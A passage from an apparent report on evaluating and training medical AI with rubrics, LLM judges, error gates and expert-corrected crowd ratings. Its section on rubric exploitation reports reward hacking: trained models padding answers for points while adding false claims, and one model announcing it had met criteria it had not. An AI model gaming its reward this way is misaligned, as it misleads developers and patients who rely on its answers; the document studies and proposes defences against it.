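A test of video consultations offers some evidence that specific criteria give more repeatable results. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's "AI co-clinician" with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and primary care physicians. Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios and scored each consultation afterwards. Each scenario had its own rubric, with items worth 0 to 2, and the residents also gave 14 global ratings from 1 to 5, such as how empathic the doctor was.

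Two actors played ten of the scenarios, so the researchers could compare how each ranked the physicians and the two AI systems. For the case-specific rubrics, agreement between the rankings (tau) ranged from 0.545 for triage to 0.878 for history taking, and was 0.915 for the total score. For the global ratings, it ranged from −0.063 to 0.862.

The ranges overlap because some of the global questions were fairly concrete. The question about how well the doctor had elicited the family history gave 0.862, while the one about whether the doctor had explained things clearly gave 0.144 and the one about addressing the patient's concerns gave the negative result. The rubric scores also had a statistical advantage, because each was the sum of several items, whose random errors partly cancel, while each global rating was a single answer. The exact values are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios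 and each actor had a separate consultation.

The specific items also showed failures that were mostly not visible in the global ratings. The AI co-clinician scored 81.7% for the quality of its management plans, fairly close to the physicians' 90.0%. On red flags, the signs of danger that a doctor must ask about, it scored 66.7% and the physicians 86.7%. In the depression scenario, it did not screen properly for self-harm. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, which could have affected both kinds of score, but it is easier to check a recording for a question about self-harm than to judge general competence from it.

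### HealthBench and rubrics as training rewards

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. An LLM judge checks a chatbot's answer against the criteria for that conversation, some of which subtract points for harmful or incorrect content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. The judge agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

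Even with a written criterion, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had two raters. Differences in how strictly physicians marked explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing context could therefore help, but only a little, because its absence explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

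Developers can also use rubrics to train models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric written by GPT-4o. In one version of the method, the reward for an answer is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls" to avoid 0.9. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 units, but the recommended initial dose is about 150 because correcting too fast can harm him.

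The rubric for this question has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends 150 units with no explanation would meet the criteria for the dose (1.0) and for avoiding overcorrection (0.9), for a reward of 36%. An answer that recommends all 780 could still earn a slightly higher reward, 38%, by meeting the criteria for the formula (1.0), the patient's data (0.7) and the interpretation of his test result (0.3).

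On HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on an LLM judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. In a further experiment, the researchers trained on some of HealthBench's conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
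| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points over plain ratings, but giving the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric raised it by 7.8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains. None of these rewards was a human preference, so the experiment can't show that rubrics beat ordinary RLHF. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored higher in the test too. The multiple-choice result doesn't have that weakness, but the gain is smaller and in a different subject.

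### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the gains from a weak judge were real. They trained a similar Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models recheck its marks. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of GPT-4o-mini's new "met" marks that all three stronger models rejected. For medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

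The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, in about equal proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, treated an implied claim as if it were stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific fact. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, the same over-optimisation that occurs with reward models.

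A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three strong models compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the same model before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

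In this conflict, the overall judgement probably deserves more trust than the structured score. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on checking truth or avoiding unwanted content. A model can earn points for presence by writing more, and the longer answers contained more false claims. The evidence is limited to LLM judges and one training run per set-up, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76% of the weight on presence and 23% on truth or avoidance, but the researchers found the same pattern there.

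Adding more penalties is difficult because the writer has to foresee the errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model struggles to predict which mistakes matter. Physicians also have difficulty foreseeing errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers and scored both versions with rubrics from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same, in one example after a hundredfold change in a dose. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

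Criteria that contain the relevant fact work better. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from a set of detailed rubrics. On the hardest hallucinations, the share of pairs in which the false and correct answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Greater detail does not help every judge, though. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, more detailed rubrics led LLM judges to call more medical answers incomplete, but the judges got no better at identifying which answers were incomplete.

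A model can also exploit a rubric by announcing that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model did this increasingly during training, even when its answers lacked the explanation the rubric required. At one point, on 41.2% of prompts, all eight of the model's answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer rank them. As a defence, the researchers had a judge quote the passage that met each criterion before giving credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping a random selection of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Farrow and colleagues found that checking an answer's claims against outside sources caught some errors that rubrics missed, but also flagged some of the original answers.

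### Rejecting serious errors before asking for preferences

With an error gate, a checker with access to the source first rejects any output with a serious error, and readers then choose among the rest by preference. This stops good marks elsewhere from making up for a dangerous mistake, as they did in the PDQI-9 totals for the metformin notes. The checker would reject the AI's metformin note for its doubled dose, so the two-line note would be chosen no matter how many readers liked the AI's note.

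A developer can apply the same rule to training pairs. If only one output passes the gate, it becomes the "chosen" example. If both pass, the raters choose between them. If both fail, the developer discards the pair or has an expert correct one of the outputs. The raters still determine style and length, but their approval can't cause a known serious error to be rewarded.

Some medical benchmarks already use a strict form of this idea. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), an AI system passes a PhysicianBench case only if it passes every checkpoint, whereas HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and adjusts the score for length. Requiring every item is too strict for a clinical note, because a clumsy sentence would count as much as a wrong drug. A gate should include only what Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues call "non-negotiable" items, such as recommending urgent care for an emergency,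 and leave out "flexible" ones, such as how much counselling to give.

The threshold matters a great deal. A gate based on even the lenient standard in Fox and colleagues' scribe audit would reject nearly every note, leaving readers almost nothing to choose from.

The gate doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Take the earlier example of an extra paragraph that adds 0.4 to a note's value but has a one-in-five chance of an error that subtracts 3. Suppose readers always prefer the longer note, the gate catches a share s of the errors, and the short note replaces any long note that fails. The average gain over always using the short note is

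0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 2.6

The gain is positive once s, the share of errors the gate catches, is above about 38%. A gate that catches 80% of the errors gives a gain of 0.22, while using readers' preferences alone gives a loss of 0.20.

The main drawback of a gate is that it also rejects good drafts. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, 5.3% of scribe drafts had a serious error. If a gate caught 80% of those drafts and wrongly rejected 10% of the others, only 1.2% of the drafts that passed would have a serious error. But the gate would reject about 14% of all drafts, and more than two thirds of those would have no serious error. That is acceptable if a doctor can quickly review the rejected drafts, but not if the hospital discards them.

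The remaining 1.2% still matters in training, because a model can learn to make the kinds of error the gate misses. Developers need to check a fresh sample of approved outputs for serious errors after each training round.

### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few expert ones

A gate requires someone to check every output, but a random sample can be enough to estimate which of two systems experts would prefer on average. Developers can have crowd raters judge many comparisons and experts judge a small subset of them, then use the difference between the two groups on that subset to correct the crowd's overall result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

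Suppose crowd raters prefer system A in 55% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400, chosen at random from the same kind of task, the crowd prefers A 54% of the time and experts 47%. The crowd overrates A by 7 points on the shared sample, so the corrected win rate is

55% + (47% − 54%) = 48%

The experts' own result was 47%. The correction raises it by one point because the crowd liked A slightly more on the 10,000 comparisons than on the 400, which suggests that the 400 happened to be a little unfavourable to A.

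Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on how often the two groups disagree about individual comparisons. If a win for A counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and ties are ignored, the variance of one rating is p(1 − p), where p is A's win rate. This is about 0.25 when p is near one half, so the average of 400 expert ratings has a variance of about 0.25/400.

The corrected estimate uses the difference between the expert's rating and the crowd's. This is +1 or −1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. If they disagree on a share d of comparisons, the average of the squared difference is d, and the variance is d minus the square of the average difference. With a gap of 7 points, that square is only 0.005, so the variance is close to d. The corrected estimate then has a variance of about

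d/400 + 0.25/10,000

The last term is small because the crowd rated so many comparisons. If we ignore it, the correction improves on the experts' own average only when d is below 0.25, meaning the two groups disagree on less than a quarter of the items.

| Disagreement between crowd and experts | Standard error of the corrected win rate (points) | Expert ratings that would be as precise on their own |
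|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 949 |
| 15% | 2.0 | 643 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 486 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 391 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 327 |

At 10% disagreement, the crowd's ratings are worth about 550 extra expert ratings. At 30%, the developer would do better to use the 400 expert ratings alone. Even at 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 44% to 52%, so the example gives good reason to reject the crowd's 55% but does not establish that experts prefer the other system.

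Disagreement rates in real data can be close to the threshold. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but the quarter rule does not apply directly because they were marking criteria as met or not met, and about 77% of marks were "met". In MultiPref, the groups disagreed on 23.6% of the comparisons where each group agreed internally, but most of those differences involved a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, a tie against a win adds only a quarter as much to the variance as two opposite winners, so crowd ratings could still have helped. They would probably help less on comparisons that divided the raters within each group.

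A slightly more complicated version applies only part of the adjustment, so even a noisier crowd can improve the estimate. At 25% disagreement, the best weight in this example is about one half, which gives 47% + 0.5 × (55% − 54%) = 47.5%. The standard error falls from 2.5 points to about 2.2. The gain disappears only when the crowd's choices are unrelated to the experts'.

The corrected win rate approximates the one these experts would have produced, including any errors they share. It applies only to the systems and tasks in the sample. If the developer retrains system A to write longer answers and the crowd likes length more than the experts do, the 7-point gap may grow, and the experts have to rate a new sample. The correction also doesn't identify which of the 10,000 crowd choices were wrong, so the developer can't use it to clean them up for training a reward model.
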